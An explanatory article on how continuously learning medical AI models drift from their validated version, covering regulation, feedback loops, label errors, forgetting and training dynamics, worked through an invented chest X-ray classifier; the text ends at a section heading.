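# Model drift in continuously learning systems: how a deployed model leaves its validated original, and how to detect and limit it

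## Locked, updated and continuously learning models

Model drift is a change in a machine learning model's behaviour caused by further training after its release. Many AI products cannot drift in this sense because the manufacturer trains and tests the model, then freezes it before sale. In a continuously learning system, the model keeps adjusting to new data while people use the product. This may improve the model, but it may also move it away from the tested version in steps too small for anyone to notice.

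Medicine has dealt with this problem longest, at least in regulation, because the maker of a medical device usually has to show how well it works before selling it, and that evidence applies to only one version. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, gives this as the reason AI devices on the European and American markets have generally been static. Industry specialists and staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote *Perspectives and Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence and Continuously Learning Systems* (Sahiner, Friedman and colleagues, 2018). It lists four risks of systems that keep learning: unanticipated outcomes, because no person takes part in the changes; a decline that goes undetected; confusion among users; and results that no longer fit the other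 software that depends on them.

### An invented chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that sorts chest X-rays into "disease" and "no disease". The program and its figures are invented and serve as the example from here on. The version that passed testing and won approval is v0, the validated original. It flags 90 of every 100 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 0.90, and misses the other 10. It clears 85 of every 100 patients without the disease, a specificity of 0.85, and raises a false alarm for the other 15.

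After release, the manufacturer updates the classifier every month. The hospitals send back 200 confirmed disease cases a month, and the manufacturer allows sensitivity to fall by at most 3 points, from 0.90 to 0.87. Each month, v0 would find about 180 of the 200 patients, and a version at the limit would find about 174, missing six more.

A diagnosis is confirmed only when someone establishes by other means that the patient had the disease, and in many fields of medicine this happens late. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay "ground truth lag". A model can therefore process an X-ray long before anyone can provide the correct reading to the model or its manufacturer.

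### Parameters, loss and minima

The classifier is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations. An X-ray enters as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights, and so on. The last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the program flags the patient if the score is above a threshold. Most of the network's parameters are weights. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million parameters.

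Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training finds them, starting from X-rays with known answers. For any setting of the parameters, written θ, the loss L(θ) measures how wrong the network's scores are on those X-rays: it is low when diseased patients score near 1 and healthy ones near 0. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter separately, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L(θ). Every parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

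θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The computer usually calculates the gradient on a small batch of images, takes a step, and repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times.

Training a model is like walking downhill in thick fog, where the walker's position is the setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. The walker can feel only the slope underfoot, and stops at the bottom of some valley. This is a local minimum, a setting from which every small change raises the loss. A deeper valley may lie beyond the next ridge, but the walker cannot detect it. The basin is all the ground from which walking downhill ends at the same bottom, or on the same connected stretch of valley floor.

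The training data determine the loss for each setting of the model's weights. When the manufacturer adds a month of new X-rays, the losses change, and v0's weights may no longer be at a minimum. Training resumes from those weights and may settle nearby or at a different minimum. The update rule lowers the loss on the current data. It doesn't use the sensitivity of 0.90 that the manufacturer measured or the answers v0 used to give, so someone has to check separately whether the tested behaviour survives.

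### Who controls the change

FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019) defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use.

A versioned adaptive model falls between a locked model and a continuously learning one. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA researchers, describes this approach. The model is trained in distinct steps, each of which produces a fixed version. The usual triggers for a step are a known change in the inputs, an observed fall in performance, a large amount of new data or a new technology. A continuously learning system instead takes in a stream of data and updates with each new case or task.

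The arrangements also differ in who controls changes to the model. Koen Cobbaert's 2021 scheme, in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society book *Software as a Medical Device*, has three scenarios. In the first, the manufacturer analyses every change and decides what to release. This covers both locked models and versions made by the manufacturer. In the second, the model learns in the field without any action by the manufacturer or user. Cobbaert's example is a program that calculates drug doses for a patient with Parkinson's disease and keeps changing over months or years as the symptoms change. In the third, the manufacturer hands the model over, and a clinician, a service engineer or even the patient adjusts it.

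RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter the scheme comes from, illustrates the third scenario with a hospital that uses a program to predict sepsis. The hospital begins to record two more blood values, procalcitonin and IL-6. The manufacturer has already shown that these work as inputs, so the hospital may train its own copy on them, following the manufacturer's procedure. The manufacturer stays responsible for the device.

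| Arrangement | When the parameters change | Who decides on a change | Review by a person before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | Never after release | No one; there is no change | Not needed |
| Versioned adaptive model, run by the manufacturer | In separate steps | The manufacturer | Yes |
| Versioned adaptive model, adjusted on site | In separate steps, at one site | The hospital or user, within the manufacturer's limits | Yes, on site |
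| Continuously learning system | During use | Nobody, case by case; the manufacturer sets limits beforehand | No |

The last column is easy to misread because there are two kinds of human review. A radiologist who looks at every X-ray and can overrule the classifier is reviewing its answers, but not what it learned overnight. RAPS points out that a product can have the first kind of review without the second.

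Real products do not always fit the table's categories, and sources use the terms differently. Sahiner and colleagues describe hybrids, which the manufacturer trains in the ordinary way and which then adjust their weights as data come in. They also count retraining at fixed intervals as continuous learning, while the FDA glossary of digital health terms lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for a continually learning one. Lee and colleagues use "learning medical AI" for planned updates and recalibration, and add that they neither assume nor advocate real-time learning at the bedside. It is therefore more useful to ask whether there is a fixed version that someone can test between the learning and the use than to rely on a product's label. The invented classifier is a versioned adaptive model as long as somebody tests each month's version before it replaces the last one. If every new version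 goes live as soon as training ends, the same classifier is a continuously learning system, even though it updates only once a month.

Where the learning happens also matters. All hospitals run the same version if updates are central, but if each site's copy learns from its own patients, twenty hospitals soon have twenty different classifiers, none of which is v0. Sometimes this divergence is intended. Sahiner and colleagues give the example of an artificial arm that its wearer controls with electrical signals from the remaining muscles. The arm has to learn one person's signals, and it keeps learning them after it leaves the clinic.

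### What a validation result certifies

A validation result is narrower than it sounds. The figures 0.90 and 0.85 hold for one set of parameters, on one population, at one time. (They also assume one threshold. A user who lowers the score needed to flag a patient will find more disease and raise more false alarms, with no learning at all.)

Locking a model fixes its parameters, but the population and date of use can still differ from those in the validation study. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a single validation study is "only a snapshot", and that nobody should call a model valid without saying where and when. In one of their cases, which is similar to the X-ray example, researchers trained a network to predict hip fractures from 17,587 radiographs. They measured its performance with the c-statistic,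 the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.78 on the test images. Its score fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched on age, sex, weight and similar characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the original score came from the way that hospital system worked, so there is little reason to expect the same score in another.

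Models can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts deaths after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues cite its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. In 2001 it predicted a mortality of 5.6%, while actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 its prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The c-statistic showed no steady decline over those ten years, so anyone monitoring only that number would have thought the formula was still accurate.

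Van Calster and colleagues still consider validation worthwhile, and want it done in more places and repeated over time. They quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group for each study. By that rule, a month of confirmed disease cases from the invented classifier would be roughly enough for one modest validation. But their argument concerns models whose parameters are fixed. Fixed parameters are the one condition that locking secured, and that condition no longer holds once the parameters also change.

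### Two ways for the result to lapse

Drift occurs either because the world changes or because the model does. Data drift is a change in the inputs, or in how the inputs relate to the right answers. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a breast screening study by de Vries and colleagues. A software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and the AI model, which had not changed, recalled three times as many women for further examination.

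Running an old X-ray through the classifier again can, in principle, distinguish model drift from data drift. A locked classifier will give the same answer as before even if the data have drifted, whereas a model that has itself drifted may give a different one. Such a change can mislead a doctor even if the new model is better on average. Sahiner and colleagues imagine a patient whose cancer a learning system assesses in January and again in March, with an update in between. The cancer looks worse in March. The treatment may be failing, or it may be working and the January version had underestimated the disease.

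Definitions of "model drift" vary. Many writers use the term when a locked model loses accuracy because the world has changed. Rotalinti and colleagues, an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator, use it when diagnostic criteria or coding systems change. Here, both cases count as data drift, and "model drift" means only a change in the model's own behaviour caused by further learning.

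In a product that learns, both usually happen at once, and a single score cannot separate them. Write S(v | D) for the score of version v on data D. Validation measured S(v0 | D0). A year and twelve updates later, the manufacturer measures S(v12 | D12), and the difference splits in two:

S(v12 | D12) − S(v0 | D0) = [S(v12 | D12) − S(v0 | D12)] + [S(v0 | D12) − S(v0 | D0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the updates, and the second is the effect of the new data on the old model. Suppose the sensitivity of the invented classifier has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. If the stored v0 scores 0.84 on the current patients, the new data lowered sensitivity by 6 points and the updates raised it by 4. If v0 still scores 0.90 on them, the updates caused the whole drop. The monthly figure is 0.88 in both cases, but they call for opposite responses.

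In an experiment with real X-rays, Burgon and colleagues found that a change in test patients could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. They updated a ResNet-18 four times while the patient mix shifted across three populations, using 300 test patients at each step, and repeated the experiment 25 times. The model scored best at the second update, when the new test set was also easiest for the previous version, so the good score owed more to the patients than to the learning. The populations were simulated mixtures and the shifts were planned, which makes the two effects easier to separate than they would be in a hospital.

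### The "reasonable envelope"

The 2018 white paper by Sahiner and colleagues grew out of a summit that Xavier University in Cincinnati held in August 2017, where FDA officials and company specialists formed a working team to study continuously learning systems. The contributors gave their own views, not those of their employers. They list several things that would build confidence in such a system, including clear triggers for change, the user's ability to reject an update, and "a reasonable envelope" that would rule out too much change in the system's behaviour. Elsewhere they suggest that accepted medical practice might supply the bounds, but they give no figure and no method for finding one.

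On 2 April 2019, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, as Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*. The discussion paper contains a similar idea, in which the manufacturer would draw a "region of potential changes" around the original device and say in advance how the model may change within it. The FDA offered this only for discussion, not as draft guidance, and rules came later. It is harder to decide how large the region should be. On an undated project page, the FDA's researchers still list as a gap in their knowledge how much change is acceptable while keeping a device's balance of benefit and risk. The 3 points of the invented classifier are therefore an assumption, and a real manufacturer would have to defend its own number.

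## Why a model that keeps learning drifts

Training changes a model's parameters whenever the gradient of the loss is not zero, and many things can change that gradient. The mix of patients changes, diseases become more or less common, doctors act on the model's answers, and hospitals record outcomes late or wrongly. Even with perfect records, training on recent cases can erase what a network learned from older ones, and the random order of the training images keeps the parameters moving when nothing else has changed. A manufacturer that mistakes one cause for another may retrain a model that should have been left alone.

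### New data differ from the old

For a model that detects disease in X-rays, the input X is the image and y is the right answer, disease or no disease. Rotalinti and colleagues name three kinds of drift. Covariate drift is a change in P(X), which happens when the images change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. Target drift is a change in P(y), which happens when the disease becomes more or less common. Concept drift is a change in P(y | X), the probability of disease given a particular image, which happens when the same image comes to mean something different.

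The mammography update that tripled recalls changed P(X) for a locked model. A model that kept learning would have trained on the altered images and might have recovered, but it might also have become less accurate at hospitals that still ran the old software. *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals* (Healthcare in Europe, 2025) describes a system that a York University team in Toronto built to predict which patients would die in hospital, using 143,049 patient encounters at seven hospitals. The team found shifts between training and use in demographics, hospital types, admission sources and laboratory tests. Moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones caused harmful shifts, but moving one the other way did not. The article is a university press text and gives no figure for the harm.

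A change in disease frequency can change a model even if the disease looks the same. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 20% of X-rays with the disease and 5% of those without. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, 20 of them show the shadow, as do 45 healthy patients, so 31% of patients with the shadow have the disease. If the number with the disease rises to 300, the counts become 60 and 35, and the share rises to 63%. With the usual loss functions, training pushes the score for a shadow towards that percentage. At a threshold of 0.5, v0 clears these patients and the retrained version flags them, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

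Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 from coughs that volunteers had recorded, using the first 70% of each of two collections for development. The share of recordings from people with COVID-19 rose over time in both collections. In Coswara, it rose from 12% of the earlier recordings (165 of 1,395) to 80% of the later ones (482 of 601), and in the other collection it rose from 43% to 64%. The models were already weak, with c-statistics of 0.67 and 0.69, and they did worse on the later recordings. Further learning helped here: retraining on a selection of newly labelled coughs raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by up to 60% in Coswara and 30% in the other collection. But the decline can't be attributed only to the changing share of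 people with COVID-19, because that share depended on who chose to send in a cough, and new variants of the virus appeared over the same period.

Clean measurements of a change in P(y | X) are harder to find. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery formula, is probably an example, because patients with the same recorded risks became less likely to die. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) reviews a later study of five machine learning models on British heart surgery data from 2012 to 2019. Those models also deteriorated, which the study attributed to changes both in the data and in how much each variable mattered. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy can't distinguish between the two. Their clearest examples of a change in P(y | X) are administrative. When a committee changes the blood sugar level that defines diabetes, the same blood test gets a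 different label from one day to the next. If the manufacturer trains on old and new records together, the model learns a compromise between the two definitions.

All these changes make the stored v0 score differently on current patients than it did at validation. The speed of the change is also a clue to its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift, such as from an ageing population, may take 5 to 10 years, while a new guideline or device can take effect within days or weeks.

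### The model changes its own training data

The X-ray classifier is partly protected from its own influence because another test can confirm the disease whether or not anyone treats it, but a program that predicts an event doctors can prevent lacks this protection. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a program that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. After a correct alarm, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop to a dangerous level. The patient's record then shows an alarm but no low blood pressure, so the alarm looks false.

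If this program has the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.85) as the X-ray classifier, and 100 of 1,000 patients would develop low blood pressure without treatment, it will flag 90 of them, along with 135 of the other 900. Suppose doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents low blood pressure in 60 of the 90. The records will then show 40 patients with low blood pressure, of whom the program flagged 30, so its sensitivity will appear to have fallen to 0.75. The 60 patients the treatment helped will count as false alarms, bringing the total to 195 among the 960 patients without low blood pressure, so its specificity will appear to have fallen to 0.80.

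Retraining on the records behind this misleading score then changes the model itself. Without treatment, 90 of the 225 flagged patients (40%) would have had low blood pressure. After treatment, the new records show it in only 30 of them (13%). Training on these records lowers the scores of similar patients to match, so the next version may not raise an alarm for patients who still need treatment.

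What happens over several rounds depends on how strongly the doctors respond. Take a group of patients with a 40% risk if untreated, and suppose that treatment cuts the risk by 0.6 times whatever the model predicts. If each version learns the rate in the latest records, the predictions follow a simple rule:

r(next) = 0.40 − 0.6 × r(last)

The predictions start at 40%, go to 16%, 30% and 22%, and gradually settle at 25%. They then match the records perfectly, but 25% is the risk for patients whom doctors are already treating on the model's advice. Anyone who read it as the risk without treatment would be badly wrong.

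Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies when repeated retraining settles in this way. Earlier theory showed that retraining reaches a fixed point, a model that further retraining reproduces, if the model has only a small influence on the data. Hardt assumes that at least a small part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, and extends the analysis to cases where the model's influence is much larger than that part. This is reassuring about stability, but the fixed point may be far from v0, and v0's validation does not cover it.

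A model's predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem cell transplant, so the patient gets no ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% for these patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records contain no evidence of this because no transplant patient received it.

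In this second loop the model looks accurate throughout. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses models that keep performing well after release while their use harms patients. It also finds that a drop in discrimination, as measured by the c-statistic, may be a sign that the model is helping. A manufacturer that retrains whenever accuracy drops could therefore undo the benefit of a helpful model while leaving a harmful one unchanged.

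In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated self-fulfilling predictions of death using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of these patients died. Whenever the current model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. They updated the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to keep the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model flags, at 20%. Then they measured the actual false positive rate on test patients whose records they had not altered.

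With complete trust in the model, the true false positive rate kept climbing with each update. Resetting the threshold did not prevent this because the altered records listed false positives as deaths. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and the model flags 180 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. If the records list all 180 as deaths, only 720 recorded survivors remain, and none of them has been flagged. Resetting the threshold to flag 20% of this group adds another 144 false positives, so the true rate becomes 324 out of 900, or 36%. The simulation also used the original, unaltered records to set the threshold, which slows the rise. In a logistic regression model, a simple formula that weights and adds the inputs, the c-statistic hardly moved because the model still ranked the patients in roughly the same order.

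The speed of the rise depended heavily on the updating method. It was fastest when the model took one training step on only the newest records, and slower when the original training data was included. A model updated yearly outperformed one unchanged since 1997 when the researchers left the records alone, but did worse with the feedback loop. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and the rise was slower when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The analysis shows how the loop could work, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

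*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated successful treatment using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for acute kidney injury. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023) explains this with sepsis. Preventing sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records used to train the second model already reflect the first one's influence. When the hospital used both models at once,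 each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They tested only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, so the figures may not apply to models that use images.

Feedback loops also arise outside medicine. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines models that train on material from the internet, where the outputs of earlier models increasingly replace human labels. How much a bias grows depends closely on whether the outputs resemble random samples from the training data. If 70% of the labels are "A", a model that answers "A" 70% of the time preserves the proportion, while one that always chooses the more likely answer raises it to 100%.

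Adam and colleagues propose detecting self-fulfilling predictions by comparing the model's recorded sensitivity before and after release. A jump suggests that its predictions are turning into labels. In the blood pressure example, recorded sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.75 because treatment had prevented many of the correctly predicted events. A change in either direction is therefore a reason to check what the doctors did. This requires records of which patients the model flagged and who acted on the flags, and Vaid recommends that health systems start keeping them promptly.

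### Late, wrong and missing labels

Late labels can mislead a model even if its predictions don't affect patients. Suppose the hospitals take three months to confirm a diagnosis and the X-ray classifier gets a new version every month. By the time the first results for v1 arrive, v2, v3 and v4 have been deployed, each without evidence of how the previous version performed. The first confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative, because doctors can often confirm severe or obvious disease sooner, so a model that trains on them immediately learns mostly from cases where its help was least needed.

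Selective checking is worse because waiting does not fix it. If the hospitals send only flagged patients for a confirmatory scan, they find the 90 diseased patients whom v0 flagged but not the 10 it missed. Every confirmed case is then one that v0 flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If the hospitals also record unflagged patients as healthy, the next version trains on 10 X-rays of diseased patients labelled "no disease". The 200 confirmed cases a month are therefore a fair test of the classifier only if the hospitals find them without relying on its answers.

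Wrong labels do more damage when the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain pattern have a disease, and the model flags patients whose predicted probability of disease is above 0.5. If clerks enter 10% of all labels wrongly at random, 82% of the patients with this pattern are still recorded as diseased, and the retrained model will flag them. If doctors instead miss half of the diseased patients with this pattern and record them as healthy, only 45% are recorded as diseased, and the retrained model will classify patients with this pattern as healthy.

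Some of these errors come from other software. Rotalinti and colleagues cite CheXpert, a tool that labels radiology reports based on their text. Its "No Finding" label can be wrong where a radiologist's wording is ambiguous. Definitions also vary, and models trained on one hospital's definition of sepsis have performed poorly at hospitals that use another. Once doctors use a model in their decisions, its errors enter the labels alongside their own. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that nobody can then tell human error from machine error in the data, and that repeated updates may eventually produce a model that predicts its own outputs instead of the disease.

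A label problem usually shows up as a good score on routine records and a poor score on independently checked cases. For the X-ray classifier, the first check is to have radiologists read a random sample of unflagged X-rays without seeing the program's answers. Disease is rarer among unflagged patients, so the sample may have to be large.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network can lose an ability even if every label is correct. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and an example with two weights shows how it happens. Suppose the classifier reduces each X-ray to two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 if there is a pale patch, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the patch has an irregular edge. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the original training data, every pale patch had an irregular edge and meant disease. v0 has the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it correctly gives these patients a score of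 1.

A new hospital then sends X-rays with smooth pale patches caused by harmless implants. Their correct score is 0, but v0 gives them 1. If training continues on these images alone, x₂ is always 0, so the loss has no slope with respect to w₂, and only w₁ changes, falling to 0. The new images now get the right score, but the old diseased X-rays also score 0, so the classifier misses them all. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would get both groups right, and training on both together would find them. The network lost its ability to detect the disease because the new training data contained no old cases.

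In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of training data matters by predicting which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar in 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They used about 11,300 weekly observations, divided into six consecutive batches. Models trained only on the latest batch fluctuated more and had larger gaps in accuracy between social groups than models trained on all earlier data. A random sample of all the earlier data did about as well as the full set, even though it was no larger than an average batch. The latest batch therefore did worse mainly because of which patients it contained, rather than its size. However, the study used logistic regression, so its results show the danger of narrow training data but do not measure forgetting in a neural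 network.

When a model forgets, its accuracy falls on older types of case but holds or improves on recent ones. Average accuracy across all cases can hide this, especially if the older types have become rare. The first check is to run the new version on stored cases from each earlier period and hospital, and compare its answers with v0's.

Long training can also damage a model's ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of image tasks, each of which required distinguishing two kinds of object. With standard training methods, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a much simpler linear model. Each score measured only how well the network learned its current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower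 it. The networks did poorly because earlier training had left them a poor starting point for the next task.

Dead units can cause this. Each unit in a layer calculates a sum, and many networks replace negative sums with zero before passing them on. If a unit's weights have shifted so far that its sum is negative for every image, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. As more units die, fewer parameters can respond to new data.

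A network that is losing its ability to learn needs more training with each successive update to reach the same accuracy on new cases, or never reaches it. The simplest check is to train a fresh network on the same data. If the fresh network does clearly better on new patients than the one that has been learning for years, the older network's past training is limiting what it can learn. Replacing it with the fresh network would solve that problem, but the manufacturer's model would then be even less closely related to v0.

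### Movement from training noise

The parameters move even when the patients, the labels and the loss all stay the same. Stochastic gradient descent trains on small random batches of images, and the slope of the loss for each batch differs a little from the slope for the whole dataset. These differences average out to zero, so one might expect the parameters to only jitter around the bottom of the loss valley.

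Many different parameter settings usually reach the lowest training error. If a network has D parameters and fits n training answers exactly, the settings that fit them form a surface with D − n dimensions, provided that each answer constrains the parameters independently. With 11 million parameters and 100,000 X-rays, this surface has 10.9 million dimensions, and the parameters can move along it without changing the network's answer on any training image.

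Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, worked out how the parameters travel along it. A simplified version needs only two parameters, a for the position across the valley and b for the position along it:

L(a, b) = ½ h(b) a²

Here h(b) is a positive number that describes how steep the valley's sides are at b, and h′(b) is the rate at which that steepness changes along the valley. Every point with a = 0 is a minimum. The slope along the valley is ½ h′(b) a², which is zero on the valley floor. But noise keeps moving a to one side or the other, and because a² is positive on both sides, the pushes along the valley add up while those across it cancel out. As a result, b moves towards places where the sides are less steep.

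This movement is slow. The jitter across the valley has a typical size of √η, where η is the learning rate, so a² is about η. Each training step moves b by the slope times η, or about η². With a learning rate of 0.001, that is a millionth per step, so the parameters need about a million steps to travel a distance of 1. Earlier work by Blanc and colleagues covered only about η^−1.6 steps, which is 63,000 here and would move the parameters by about 0.06. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to the full million steps and allowed for other kinds of noise, which can add random wandering along the valley floor to the steady push. All these figures ignore constant factors.

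Settings on the same floor give the same outputs on the training images but may give different outputs on new ones, and moving along the floor sometimes improves the model. Li and colleagues prove this for a simple model with d inputs, of which only k matter. When random errors in the labels supply the noise, the model can learn the right answer from roughly k ln d examples. When started from certain points, gradient descent without noise needs at least on the order of d examples. With 10,000 inputs of which 10 matter, that is about 92 examples compared with 10,000, again ignoring constants. The movement may improve accuracy, but it still takes the model away from the version the manufacturer tested.

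The proof assumes a learning rate η close to zero and a fixed set of training data. Under those conditions the parameters stay in one basin, since crossing into another should take a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/η. Real products use larger learning rates and keep adding data, so the theory is more useful for explaining why the parameters move than for predicting how far they will move in a month.

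A manufacturer can estimate the effect by running the same update twice from the same starting version, changing only the random order of the images. If the two updated versions disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the starting version, noise explains much of the change. If they agree but both differ from the starting version, the data is the more likely cause.

### Telling the causes apart

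Several causes often act together. Rotalinti and colleagues note that in sepsis, early treatment in response to a model can change the patients' measurements, the tests doctors order and the link between measurements and outcomes, all at once. They suggest checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and then whether the labels have. With a product that learns, it makes sense to run v0 on the current cases before any of these checks. The checks below can narrow down the cause but can't prove it.

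| Cause | Sign | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs have changed | v0 gives more or fewer alarms than before, perhaps at one site only | Compare scanners, software versions and patient characteristics with those at validation |
| Disease frequency has changed | The share of confirmed cases rises or falls | Count cases by month, and ask whether the way patients enter the data has changed |
| The same input has a new meaning | v0 loses accuracy although the inputs look the same | Look for new diagnostic criteria, codes or treatments |
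| Treatment prevents the predicted event | Alarms look false mainly where doctors acted on them | Compare flagged patients who did and did not receive treatment, allowing for how ill they were |
| Predictions make themselves come true | Recorded sensitivity jumps after release | Find out whether the prediction affected the patient's care or the recorded outcome |
| Labels are late, wrong or selective | Scores are good on routine records and poor on independently checked cases | Have experts review a random sample that includes unflagged patients |
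| Catastrophic forgetting | Accuracy falls on older types of case and holds on recent ones | Run v0 and the new version on stored cases from each period and site |
| Loss of plasticity | Updates take longer or achieve less than they used to | Train a fresh network on the same data and compare |
| Training noise | Answers change although data and loss are steady | Repeat the update with a different random order |

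## How learning reaches a different local minimum, and when that matters

All of these causes act on a model through its loss. Each round of training starts where the last one stopped, so the result depends on the order in which the data arrived as well as on the data itself. Even a loss with one parameter shows how this can move a model permanently away from v0.

### A model that does not come back

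Take a model with a single parameter, w, and the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + a·w

The first term comes from the original training data. It has two valleys, with floors at w = −1 and w = 1, and a ridge of height 1 between them at w = 0. The second term represents the effect of newer data, which tilts the landscape. At release, a = 0 and v0 is at w = −1.

Suppose newer data lower a to −0.5. This raises the loss on the left and lowers it on the right, so the right-hand valley is now deeper, with a minimum loss of −0.51 compared with 0.48 on the left. Gradient descent with small steps stays in the left-hand valley because it follows only the local slope, 4w³ − 4w + a. Starting from w = −1, it moves to the nearest point where the slope is zero, w = −0.93, and stops there.

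As a keeps falling, the left-hand valley gets shallower. For w below 1.15, the part of the slope that comes from the original data, 4w³ − 4w, is at most 8/(3√3), or about 1.54. Once a drops below −1.54, the total slope is negative all the way to about w = 1.15, so the left-hand valley disappears and w slides into the right-hand one. If the data later go back to what they were, a returns to 0 and the ridge reappears, but the model is now on the other side of it.

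| Effect of newer data, a | Where w rests as a falls | Where w rests as a rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | −0.93 | 1.06 |
| −1.0 | −0.84 | 1.11 |
| −1.5 | −0.65 | 1.15 |
| −1.6 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The model ends at w = 1, although its training data are the same as at release. Only a push in the opposite direction with a > 1.54 would bring it back. A manufacturer that notices a problem and resumes training on the original dataset may therefore not get v0 back, so it needs a stored copy.

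The steps in w are also very uneven. As a falls from 0 to −1.5, w moves by 0.35, but when a changes by only another 0.1, w moves by 1.81. If a had turned back at −1.5, w would have returned to −1. A year of small monthly movements is therefore weak evidence that next month's will be small. Real training takes larger and noisier steps, so it can cross a ridge before the valley disappears.

### Different parameters, same answers

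Whether the move from −1 to 1 matters depends on how the model uses w. Suppose the model scores an X-ray as w²x, where x is 1 if there is a pale patch and 0 if there is not. Since (−1)² and 1² are equal, the two versions give the same score to every X-ray, so the move does not matter. In such a model, new X-rays could not produce the tilt a·w, because the loss on them would depend only on w². The tilt would have to come from something else, such as a penalty on the weights.

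Real networks have a great many symmetries of this kind. The most familiar comes from swapping hidden units, the units between the input and the final score. Suppose a shadow on one side of the chest means disease, while matching shadows on both sides are harmless. Let x₁ be 1 for a shadow on the left and x₂ be 1 for a shadow on the right. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

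score = h₁ + h₂

The first unit responds to a shadow on the left alone and the second to a shadow on the right alone, so the score is 1 for one shadow and 0 for none or two. If the units swap all their weights, the four incoming weights change sign but every score stays the same. A layer with 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and layers in practical networks often have hundreds of units. In networks that replace negative sums with zero, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the scores unchanged.

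The distance between two versions' parameters therefore cannot show by itself whether the product behaves differently.

### The loss barrier

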